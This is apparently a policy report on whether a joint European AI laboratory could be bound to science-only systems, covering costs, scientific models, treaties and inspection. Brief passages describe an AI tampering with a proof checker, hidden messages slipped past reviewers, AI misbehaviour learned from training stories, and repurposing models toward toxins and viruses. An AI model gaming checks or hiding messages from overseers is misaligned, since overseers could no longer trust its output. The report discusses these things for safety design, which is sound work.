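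Delay before the laboratory buys its chips causes a different problem. The laboratory would get newer chips for its money, but the leading companies would also be spending more. Suppose governments agree on a fixed budget large enough to match the best models, then take five years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, about as long as CERN's founders took. If the cost of matching the best models doubles every year, the budget will cover only one thirty-second of that cost by the time the laboratory opens.

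Doubling every year is too slow to match recent growth. OpenAI's figures for compute in 2017 and 2026 imply growth of about 2.3 times a year. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that a narrower measure, the cost of chips and energy for training the most expensive models, had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Growth may be faster now. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would be growth of 2.7 times a year from the roughly $7 billion that Epoch AI estimated it spent in 2024.

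| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Share of the cost covered after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Simple doubling | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| 2.3 times | OpenAI's compute spending, 2017 to 2026 | 1/2.3 | 1/62 |
| 2.4 times | Training costs, from 2016 | 1/2.4 | 1/80 |
| 2.7 times | OpenAI's compute spending, 2024 to 2026 | 1/2.7 | 1/136 |

OpenAI's totals include compute for its customers. None of these growth rates can last indefinitely. If its spending on compute kept growing 2.3 times a year, OpenAI would spend about $3 trillion on it in 2031, roughly a tenth of the current US economy. Investors may well stop funding that growth before then. But even if growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the laboratory would open with less than a seventh of what it needed.

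Governments would do better to shorten the delay than to promise to keep up, which they could not afford. If the €10.5 billion a year for CFG's laboratory grew 2.3-fold each year for five years, the members would owe around €650 billion a year, more than the German federal government spends. With an EU legal form that takes one year instead of five, the laboratory would have nearly half of the budget it needs, which is still too little to match the companies.

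A laboratory that does not try to match the most advanced AI models avoids most of this growth in costs. It might aim to build a model that predicts when a fusion plasma will become unstable, accurately enough for engineers to use. That target stays fixed while the tools improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Even at 14 months, a training run that costs €10 million today would cost about €500,000 in five years, without any fall in chip prices. The cost of training scientific models may fall more slowly, but it should also fall.

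The laboratory's chips would still age, and it could still overrun on anything it had to invent. If a plasma model needs measurements that nobody has made, someone may have to build new instruments, which could run over budget as ITER and the LHC did. If negotiations take too long, a company might publish a good enough model first and leave the laboratory without a purpose. The founders could limit both risks by starting with fields that already have good data and buying the first computer before settling everything else.

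## Could a laboratory limited to science build useful AI?

A laboratory limited to science could build useful AI in fields where scientists have good measurements or reliable simulations. AlphaFold and the best machine-learning weather models contain no information about people, and they are among the most useful scientific AI systems so far. But the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 were trained on enormous amounts of human writing. A laboratory that excluded such systems would fall well behind in mathematics and in any work that involves reading papers, writing software or planning research.

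### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years, but AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the order of the amino acids. It first searches public databases for related proteins in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 uses many such clues to predict where the atoms go.

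Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, without any text about people. It also had the model predict about 350,000 further structures and used the confident predictions as extra training data.

AlphaFold was tested blind in 2020 at CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), by John Jumper and colleagues, reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

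EMBL's bioinformatics institute has published AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures since 2021. By then, experiments had determined the structure of about 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and AlphaFold's confident predictions covered 58%. Much of the remainder is in stretches that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold also gives only one static structure for a molecule that moves, and it is poor at predicting the effect of a single mutation, so biologists treat its predictions as very good hypotheses. Adding knowledge about people to AlphaFold would not fix any of these weaknesses.

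A public laboratory could probably have built AlphaFold, since the data were free and the final training run was cheap, but DeepMind had the team to do it. Universities have since shown that they can build comparable models. DeepMind withheld the code when it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and six months later researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy.

### Weather

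The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation with 23 member states, is the closest thing to a working example of a multinational laboratory that builds AI only for science. Since February 2025 it has run a machine-learning model called AIFS alongside its conventional model, which forecasts the weather by solving the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer.

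AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather, from 1979 onwards. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts temperature, wind, humidity and pressure six hours ahead. It uses that prediction as its next input, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast. Training an early version took about a week on 64 chips, or roughly 11,000 GPU hours, which is about 0.01% of EFAI's planned annual allowance.

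According to ECMWF, its AI weather model, AIFS, beats the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. A forecast also takes about a thousand times less energy. But its grid is coarser, with points about 30 kilometres apart instead of nine, and it still needs the conventional system to work out the starting state from satellite and ground measurements.

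Rare events are a more serious weakness, because a model trained on past data has few examples of them. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than several leading AI models. People need these forecasts most, so it is sensible to run both kinds of model, as ECMWF does.

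Companies were also the first to build competitive AI weather models. Huawei, Nvidia and DeepMind did so in 2022 and 2023 using ECMWF's free data, and ECMWF produced the first version of its own model, AIFS, in October 2023. ECMWF caught up quickly because it already had the data, the forecasters and a daily test of its predictions, none of which a new organisation would have had.

### Particle collisions

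The model that CERN and Mistral announced in October 2026 is at a much earlier stage. CERN wants it to reconstruct collisions, flag unexpected signals and evaluate designs for future detectors. CERN needs this help because the LHC's experiments have stored about a million terabytes of data, and an upgrade due around 2030 will produce ten times as many collisions.

Simulation supplies the training data because nobody knows the right answers for real collisions. A simulator begins with a known event and calculates which particles come out and what signals they would leave in the detector. The model learns to recover the particles from the signals. Making simulated examples takes only computing time, so CERN can produce billions of them, including examples of rare processes.

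A model trained on simulated data also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator gets part of the detector slightly wrong, a model that looks for unexpected signals might flag the discrepancy as new physics. Physicists know this problem well from existing machine learning, and correct for it by comparing simulations with real data on processes they already understand. CERN's AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 likewise requires scientists to validate their models and understand the uncertainty in the results.

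There are no measured results yet, and Mistral might still start from one of its language models. One hint that it won't is its purchase of the physics start-up Emmi AI earlier in the year, reported in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026). One of Emmi's founders now runs Mistral's engineering AI, so the company has people who build physics models without starting from a language model.

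### What general-purpose models did in 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlights the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods, unless a great many other hard problems are easy too. The release also settled an open question by showing that randomness does not help a computer with very little memory.

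OpenAI's mathematical results took little effort per problem. Most came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Other companies' models produced similar results. Aaronson's (2026) *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. In December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistical patterns in class groups, algebraic objects that number theorists attach to number systems. The proof shows that the average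 size of one part of these groups is exactly 2. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, a team of agents called Cogentic, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

These systems are general-purpose models rather than mathematical specialists. OpenAI stressed that its disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture in May came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics (OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*). *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that Gemini has worked on research problems in mathematics, physics and computer science under the direction of experts. Such models learn from books, websites, conversations and code. To predict what a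 person will write next, a model has to learn a lot about what people want and believe, including what they believe about AI.

### The dilemma

A joint laboratory that builds only systems limited to science by design would therefore give up the tools behind the results of 2026. It could keep those tools by letting scientists use a general-purpose model under rules, but it would then lose the safety reason for the limit, because the model would still understand people.

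The strict limit is a small handicap for proteins and weather but a large one in mathematics, where researchers have compared the two kinds of system directly. The table uses results from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) and *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026). In all three tests, the systems had to write proofs that Lean accepted.

| Test | Specialised system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
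| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | AlphaProof: 50 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78 |
| 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD exam | Leanstral 1.5: 34 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 90 |
| 492 open conjectures about integer sequences | AlphaProof Nexus: 44 | Claude Opus 4.8: 147 |

The general-purpose models had only simple tools, such as a search of Lean's library and error messages from the checker. Moalla and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, matched the specialist AlphaProof's 50 solutions on the first test with a spending cap of less than $0.30 per problem. A laboratory only loosely limited to science could have had that result without training a model.

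AlphaProof is the most relevant of the specialised systems, because it comes close to being science-only by design. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. It then learned by trial and error, trying to prove or disprove millions of statements while Lean checked its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored enough for a silver medal.

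Even AlphaProof depended on a general-purpose model. There were far too few problems in Lean to train it, so a version of Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. The finished prover does not contain Gemini, and a list of formal statements reveals very little about human psychology. But a laboratory strictly limited to science would have to get its training problems from somebody else's general-purpose model or pay many mathematicians to write them.

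The table exaggerates how much strictness reduces performance, though, since AlphaProof is also older and much smaller. Its network has only 3 billion parameters. Its main practice phase took about 80,000 chip-days, or 1.9 million chip-hours, and EFAI's annual allowance would cover that about 50 times over, though on different chips. Nobody has published how well a prover of this type could perform with the resources of a frontier model. It would surely beat AlphaProof but would probably still trail the general-purpose models, because mathematicians put most of what they know into papers and lectures, and a model that can read all of them has more to learn from.

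A fairer comparison uses the same language model on both sides. AlphaProof Nexus combines agents based on Gemini with AlphaProof, which they can use for individual steps. It solved 9 of 353 open problems from mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, including two that had been open since 1970, according to Aarhus University. Moalla and colleagues gave the same Gemini model only their simple tools, and on five open Erdős problems it did at least as well as AlphaProof Nexus for less money. Gemini had apparently become good enough that AlphaProof added little.

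Outside mathematics, general-purpose and specialised models are often used together. A general-purpose model cannot predict the position of each atom in a protein from its amino acid sequence, but it can run AlphaFold, read the result, search the literature and suggest an experiment. In biology, a laboratory that built only specialised models would need people to do this work, as they did until about 2024, and they would do it more slowly.

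### Filtering the training data

One option might be to train a general-purpose model on data that excludes dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed documents related to the subject. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects, and they resisted relearning the missing knowledge when retrained on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But they could still use dangerous information when someone included it in a prompt.

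That is encouraging for narrow subjects. Knowledge of people is harder to filter out because it is in almost everything people write. Even chemistry papers contain some, as do the comments programmers write for each other in their code. A filter strict enough to remove all of it would leave only measurements, formulas and code without comments. And if the findings of *Deep Ignorance* apply here, the model could still learn about people from whatever its users showed it.

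Meta's Galactica shows the result of a milder filter on training data. In 2022 the company trained this language model mostly on scientific papers, reference works and other technical sources. It was good for its time at recalling equations, but it also wrote convincing nonsense in the style of a research paper, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Modern training methods would make a better Galactica, but its training data would still include psychology, economics and many papers about AI.

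Removing only the text about AI systems from a model's training data may be more realistic. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues varied how much text about AI their models saw in training. Models that saw more stories of AI behaving badly made bad choices more often in tests. Adding documents about AI behaving well reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and worked better than removing text about AI. The tests again had a small model answer questions about hypothetical situations. A large model that has never read about AI might also work out what it is from the tasks people give it.

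No one has yet built a frontier-sized model that can read and reason but has no usable knowledge of people, and those requirements may contradict each other. A joint laboratory could usefully test how much knowledge of people can be removed by filtering training data, since companies have little reason to remove it from their chatbots. The laboratory's other plans should not depend on the result.

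### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can also accept a proof without trusting its author, because the proof assistant Lean checks every step mechanically. If a proof of the right statement passes, it is correct, even if it came from a system that understands people well and tries to deceive them.

This makes it possible to run a powerful general-purpose model on a computer with no network connection and let out only a proof. Adamczewski's benchmark already works in much the same way. Each attempt uses three isolated environments. The model writes its proof in the first, a clean copy of Lean compiles it in the second, and a checker compares the result with the original statement in the third. Adamczewski separated them because a model with access to its own copy of Lean could otherwise tamper with the test. A laboratory would also want to strip out comments and rename variables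 before anyone read the proof, since a long proof has plenty of room for hidden messages.

One gap in the method is that people have to write the formal statement, and they get this wrong. Moalla and colleagues found several errors in a public collection of formal conjectures when their system "disproved" the faulty versions. It disproved the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago, because the formal version had left out a condition. These errors were easy to notice because the disproofs were short. A subtle error in a definition that nobody had examined for years would be harder to catch.

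A laboratory that let out only checked proofs would also leave a gap in understanding. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to explain one construction, and it pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper. The laboratory would have forbidden that conversation, and its researchers would have known that the conjecture was true but not much about why.

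Specialised provers fit the same arrangement, carry less risk if the barriers fail, and are good enough for a lot of ordinary work. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that did well in competitions, such as Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam contest for undergraduates. A strict system can also do without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million computer-generated theorems, and in 2024 solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past Olympiads.

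Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, and a predicted protein structure within months if someone does the experiment. Testing a proposed cancer drug may take ten years. A laboratory has to put more trust in the AI system itself when its results take longer to check.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who signed Parisi's manifesto, would restrict what an AI system tries to do instead of what it knows. He and his colleagues set out the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of their "Scientist AI" proposes theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each is. The other part uses those theories to answer questions, again with probabilities. If asked how likely a compound is to damage the liver, it might answer 30%, because the plausible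 theories disagree. The system would have no goals of its own and would take no actions.

An ordinary language model learns to continue a text, whether or not it is true. A Scientist AI would treat the text as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would try to explain why. The author may have been right, mistaken or lying. This should make the system more honest, but it also means that the system has to model people well. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guard on other AI systems, estimating the chance that a proposed action would harm someone, which a system that knew only physics could not do.

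Scientist AI's design would not limit it to science, despite its name. It is meant to be safe because it would model human behaviour without having any goal of influencing it. Whether training can produce a powerful predictor without goals is an open question. A user could also turn the system into an agent fairly easily by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to bring about some result and carrying it out, so the laboratory would still need rules about use.

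The 2025 paper is a research plan. Researchers have tried one of the methods it would build on, generative flow networks, on smaller tasks such as proposing molecules, but a system that weighs theories across all of science is a long way from that. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the plan, with about $30 million. A joint laboratory could suit the next stage, because the work needs patience and a lot of compute and has no obvious product. It would be a research project in AI safety, though, and biologists who want help next year would need other tools.

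### Which fields suit a restricted laboratory?

A strict limit suits fields where the data are measurements or simulations, the question stays the same from year to year, and someone can check the answers independently. Weather and protein structure meet these conditions, and particle physics and fusion probably do too. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used a model trained on past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. The obstacle in fusion is that the records belong to separate experiments, often in formats that don't match. A laboratory whose members own those experiments would be well placed to combine them.

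| Field | What the AI learns from | Does a strict limit work? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Decades of public records | Yes |
| Protein structure | A public archive of experiments | Yes |
| Particle physics | Simulated collisions | Probably, but the CERN model is untested |
| Fusion plasmas | Sensor records from separate experiments | Probably, if the members share them |
| Mathematics | Formal proofs and mathematical text | Partly: useful provers, but far behind the best |
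| Drug research | Molecules at first, later patients | For the early stages only |
| Reading papers, writing software, planning research | Human writing | No |

Only some drug research requires knowledge of people. A model of how molecules bind to proteins doesn't need it, but clinical trials raise questions about which patients will take their pills and how they describe their pain.

The last row matters even for the fields at the top, because all scientists spend much of their day reading, programming and planning. CERN accepts general-purpose AI. Its strategy is to adopt mature tools from outside, for administration as well as research, and to develop its own only where its work needs something that nobody else supplies. A joint laboratory could do the same, training strict models of plasmas and proteins while its engineers write the code with a company's chatbot. The limit would then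 apply only to what the laboratory builds and releases. This is a narrower promise than having no system in the building that understands people, but the laboratory could keep it without giving its staff worse tools than everyone else has.

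## Could it bind itself to science-only systems?

A joint laboratory could credibly promise to stick to science-only systems, provided its members had little to gain from breaking the promise. A modest laboratory that trains models of plasmas or proteins could meet that condition. A laboratory that owned a frontier model and let only scientists use it probably could not, because its members would already have the valuable system and could break the promise just by changing who may log in.

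### CERN's promise

Under Article II of CERN's Convention, the organisation has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The article also limits CERN to a short list of activities, mainly research on high-energy particles and cosmic rays and cooperation among physicists. The military clause is worded the same in FCDO (1960), the British foreign ministry's copy of the original treaty, so it has not changed since 1953.

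For more than 70 years, CERN has kept its promise not to do military work, but it has had little temptation to break it. An army has little use for a proton collider, and knowing the mass of the Higgs boson doesn't help anyone build a weapon. If a government wants the skills of CERN's engineers for military work, it can hire similar people at home.

The Convention also places few obligations on members. They may use CERN's published results for any purpose, and Article III lets them withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. No inspector checks that CERN avoids military work, but thousands of visiting physicists can see what the accelerators do.

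Governments would have more to gain from diverting an AI laboratory to other uses than from diverting a collider. The same chips can train a plasma model or a chatbot, and many of the same engineers could do both jobs. The transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, also works on proteins and weather records. A collider would have to be rebuilt to serve such a different purpose.

Copying CERN's clause against military work would therefore not limit a laboratory to scientific systems, because the laboratory could still build a chatbot for schools. Founders who want it to be both civil and scientific have to write down a science-only limit as well. That limit could not replace the military clause, since a scientific model could be a model of explosives.

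CERN's duty to publish is also harder to copy. In particle physics, openness supports the ban on military work because outsiders can see that the laboratory does none. In chemistry or biology, publishing a model proves what the laboratory built but also makes it available to any army. A laboratory that adopted CERN's wording unchanged would have no clear right to withhold a dangerous model.

### When would a member keep the rule?

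Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if others can believe it because breaking it would be difficult, visible or costly. For one member of a laboratory, a simple version of the condition is:

Gain from breaking the rule < chance of detection × penalty + value of staying in

Suppose the penalty for breaking the rule is €200 million, the other members have a 50% chance of catching a country that breaks it, and membership is worth €100 million to that country. The right-hand side is then €200 million. If the country could gain €50 million by secretly training a commercial chatbot on the laboratory's computer, it would keep the rule.

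If the forbidden system were worth €2 billion, the country would break the rule. Better inspection would not stop it, because even certain detection would raise the cost of breaking the rule to only €300 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed €3.8 billion to deter it. That is about 20 years' budget for a science laboratory that costs €193 million a year, and few parliaments would accept such a risk.

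The formula assumes that a cheating member loses the value of membership even if nobody catches it, perhaps because it has moved its best engineers out of the joint work. If it loses membership only when caught, the chance of detection applies to both terms and the limit falls to €150 million.

| Gain from breaking the rule | Membership lost either way | Membership lost only if caught |
|---|---|---|
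| €50 million | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| €180 million | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| €2 billion | Breaks it | Breaks it |

A rule that holds when the laboratory opens may not hold for long. If the gain from breaking it starts at €50 million and doubles every year, it reaches €200 million after two years.

A member's gain from building a forbidden model depends on what it could get elsewhere. A country that can buy a good chatbot from a company has little reason to build a worse one in secret. The main advantage of a small laboratory is that it would have too little computing power to build a competitive model quickly. A computer at LUMI-AI's price of €388 million would have about 7,800 chips if each cost €50,000, including its share of the building. It could supply about 68 million GPU hours a year, so the estimated 500 to 800 million hours for a frontier model in mid-2026 would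 take seven to 12 years. Newer chips would shorten this, but the laboratory would still be a poor place to build a forbidden frontier model.

The incentives are the opposite for a frontier model that is limited to science only by a rule about its use. The members have already paid to train it, so they could break the rule and immediately have a general-purpose system at almost no extra cost.

The condition also covers only the case where one member cheats the others. If all the members change their minds, nobody is left to impose the penalty. Even a single member that cheats might go unpunished. Two-thirds of CERN's members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations, but they would have to replace its funding.

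### How the EU loosened a civil-only rule

Members can later agree to relax a civilian-only rule, as the EU did in 2025. The regulation that created Horizon Europe, the research programme that pays for RAISE, required the programme's research to focus exclusively on civil applications. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and the Council* records that the Commission proposed an exception on 22 April 2025. The exception became law eight months later through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), which cites Russia's war against Ukraine and defence start-ups' difficulty raising money.

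The exception covered only the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which funds start-ups and other small companies. The Accelerator could now support products with both civilian and military uses, and its scheme for growing companies could invest in defence technology. According to *Dual-use and defence technologies*, a product counts as dual use under these rules only if it has a credible market in both areas, so a possible military use is not enough.

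On 17 June 2026, the European Commission announced the funding change in *EU research and innovation funding expands to defence and dual-use technologies*. Science Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence* describes a €100 million fund for defence start-ups, the first defence scheme under Horizon Europe.

A week later, the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) set out the governments' position on the programme for 2028 to 2034. The governments want to make "dual-use by design" a principle of the whole programme and to keep funding defence innovation, up to a cap. The European University Association's *Analysis of the Council of the EU's partial general approach on FP10* (2026) warns that this could affect the programme's civil character. The association would prefer clearly identified calls for dual-use research, with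 strong safeguards. The European Parliament must approve the final text, so it could still narrow the change.

Nobody broke the law or hid anything, and with a war nearby the governments may well have been right. But the episode is a warning for anyone relying on a similar rule for AI. The universities saw the change coming and opposed funding for defence-only projects, but the governments kept that funding in their position. Neither the 2025 exception nor the next programme needs every government's consent.

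CERN's rules would have made this much harder, because a single government can block an amendment to the Convention. In December 1967, the Council recommended a revision allowing CERN to have more than one laboratory, but it did not take effect until January 1971.

### Six ways to bind the laboratory

Founders could combine several methods, which differ in who could undo them.

| Method | Who could undo it | How fast | How visibly | Kind of system it suits |
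|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text that only unanimity can change | All the members together, or some of them by leaving | Years to amend; one to two years to leave | Publicly | Both |
| Limits on training data | The director, or an engineer with access | A day | Secretly, unless somebody checks | By design |
| Published training records | The director | At the next training run | A missing record is obvious, but a false one is not | Mainly by design |
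| Outside inspection of compute use | The members or the laboratory, by refusing entry | A day | The inspectors would know at once | Mainly by design |
| Licence terms | Any user who ignores them | Immediately | Usually secretly | Mainly by use |
| Separate funding | The members, in their next budget | About a year | In the published accounts | Both |

### Treaty text

A unanimity rule strongly protects against a few governments changing their minds, but members can get around it. CERN's members can agree at any time to dissolve the organisation, and nothing would stop them from founding a new one with the same staff and different rules. A member can also withdraw on its own, and if it gives notice in December, it is out a year later. The treaty cannot stop it from then copying the laboratory's work at home.

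An AI laboratory's council could also get around the text by interpreting it broadly. CERN's Council can approve new programmes by a two-thirds majority if they fall within the organisation's purposes. The council of an AI laboratory might likewise decide that a model of how scientists argue counts as science. A member that disagreed could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under a clause like CERN's, but no member would do so if they all supported the new programme.

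A list of permitted subjects and data would leave less room for argument than a ban on "general-purpose AI", whose meaning is likely to change. The treaty could, for example, allow only measurements, simulations and formal proofs. But making the rule hard to break would make it equally hard to correct, and AI researchers will probably invent methods that the drafters did not foresee. The founders could handle this by letting a simple majority add restrictions and requiring unanimity to remove them.

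### Training data and records

A limit on training data is the most direct way to keep a system science-only by design. The limit has to cover the weights engineers start from as well as the data they add. Otherwise, they could retrain a language model on particle collisions and still comply. The founders would also have to decide whether to accept data prepared by a general-purpose model, such as the math problems that Gemini translated into formal language for AlphaProof.

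Outsiders can partly check whether a system is limited to science by examining it once it is finished. If a plasma model accepts only sensor readings and returns only the chance of an instability, nobody can chat with it. A model that processes scientific papers is much harder to check, because testers can never try every question that might reveal what information about people it contains.

Published records help with such cases. Before training, the laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of its data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. It would also save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. An inspector could then choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training for each from the saved copy at its start, using the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed a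 method of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They tested it on language models far smaller than today's, so a laboratory would need to test whether it works at full scale.

This method can show how the laboratory trained a particular model, but it cannot rule out a second model that an engineer might have trained without recording it. Training records also do little for a system that is limited to science only by how it is used, since everyone knows that it has learned about people. Logs of who used that system and for what would be more useful, but the laboratory could not publish many of them without exposing unfinished research.

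### Inspecting the computers

Inspectors can look for an undeclared model by comparing the hours the chips were busy with the hours in the published records. Suppose a machine supplies 68 million GPU hours a year and the records account for 95% of them. The missing 3.4 million hours would be enough for about 100 repeats of AlphaFold 2's final training run, but only a ninth of the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Inspectors could therefore rule out a secret large model but miss many small ones.

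Inspectors would also find it hard to detect a member downloading and adapting an open-weight chatbot, since the adaptation may take only a few hundred hours. Counting hours won't reveal this, so they would need a list of approved weights and the right to see which files the machines load. Such a breach is less worrying than it looks, because the member would gain a system that anyone could already run. Stopping it matters mostly if the laboratory has promised to keep such systems away from its restricted models.

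If a general-purpose model is science-only by use, inspectors can learn almost nothing from the number of hours it runs, because a thousand hours of protein research look much like a thousand hours of writing propaganda. They would have to read users' requests and judge which ones were scientific, which would be difficult when the user was, for example, a psychologist who studies persuasion.

The treaty has to guarantee the inspectors' access, because immunity like CERN's would otherwise let the laboratory keep them out. Members might refuse to extend that access to their national computers. If the laboratory ran on computing time that members contributed, as EFAI plans to, inspectors would need permission from every country that owned a machine. Even then, they could inspect only the work done in the hours set aside for the laboratory. They could not inspect a member that repeated the work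 elsewhere with engineers who had learned the methods in the joint project.

### Licences and published models

Once the laboratory publishes a model's weights, it can only ask people to follow the licence. Universities and drug companies probably will, because a court could punish them if they didn't. An intelligence service or a criminal group has little reason to comply, and the laboratory may never find out how they used the model. The laboratory can write stricter terms for its next model, but it can't recall copies people already have.

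Models with no knowledge of people can still be dangerous when someone changes their purpose. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with software that their company used to design medicines. The software normally avoided molecules likely to be toxic, but the researchers made it look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and an attacker would still have needed chemists and controlled ingredients.

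Leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps less once people can retrain the model. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. James Black and colleagues (2025) then retrained it on 110 viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting the sequences of other viruses. Its abilities were still limited, but others could retrain better models in the same way.

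These cases don't justify secrecy in every field. A published model of particle collisions wouldn't be much use to someone building a chatbot, since starting from an existing language model would be easier. Armed forces can use better weather forecasts, but so can farmers and sailors, and armed forces already have forecasters. The laboratory should keep private the weights of the few models that could help someone make a weapon, so that it can cut off users who break the rules.

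Keeping the weights in-house matters even more for a system that is science-only by use, because anyone with a copy can ignore the restriction. Licensing weights to approved companies, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose, would give a science-only laboratory more firms to supervise and a financial reason not to be strict with them.

### Separate funding

The founders could also keep general-purpose AI out of the laboratory's budget. Governments that wanted such systems would fund a separate organisation with its own staff and computers. Members would then gain less from breaking the rule, because they could pursue their other plans legitimately elsewhere.

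CERN has two financial rules that an AI laboratory could copy. The Director-General needs the Finance Committee's permission to move money between the main budget headings, which makes it harder to start an unapproved project quietly. The Director-General may also accept gifts only if their conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes. At an AI laboratory, the rule on gifts would stop a company from paying for a plasma model on condition that the laboratory also trained a sales assistant.

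Separate budgets are less effective when members contribute computing time, because an hour that a government promised for plasma research can be used to train something else. They also last only until the members approve different ones. A foundation could make changing them more expensive by placing money in a trust that pays the laboratory only while independent inspectors confirm it is following the science-only rule. The trust would have to be large compared with what the members hoped to gain by breaking the rule, so it would suit a small laboratory better than a frontier one.

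### Do existing plans contain such a rule?

No European government plan published by early December 2026 contains a binding rule that would limit the laboratory to science-only systems, whether by restricting their design or their use. The best-known think-tank blueprint has no such rule either, and its aims would make one hard to add.

The Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to develop AI that protects Europe against "cyber, disinformation, and terror threats". A system that recognises disinformation has to represent what readers believe and what might persuade them, and one that helps to prevent terrorism has to predict what people intend to do, though software that finds flaws in other software might need little knowledge of people. A laboratory building all of these systems could not be science-only by design, and because police forces and security agencies would be among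 the obvious users, it could not be science-only by use either.

The centre never promised to limit its laboratory to science, so this is not inconsistent. But the legal form it recommends, an EU Joint Undertaking, would weaken any such promise because it is quicker to change, as well as to set up, than a treaty organisation. In 2024 EU governments took about five months to amend the regulation behind one Joint Undertaking, EuroHPC, so that it could develop AI factories, which are computing centres for start-ups and researchers.

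EFAI is closer to a science laboratory, but according to the Élysée, its founders also want it to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty and produce a new generation of start-ups. Europeans mostly buy general-purpose AI from American and Chinese providers, so becoming less dependent on them means building more general-purpose AI in Europe. Start-ups will want to sell to any paying customer, and a licence that allowed only scientific work would shut them out of most of the market.

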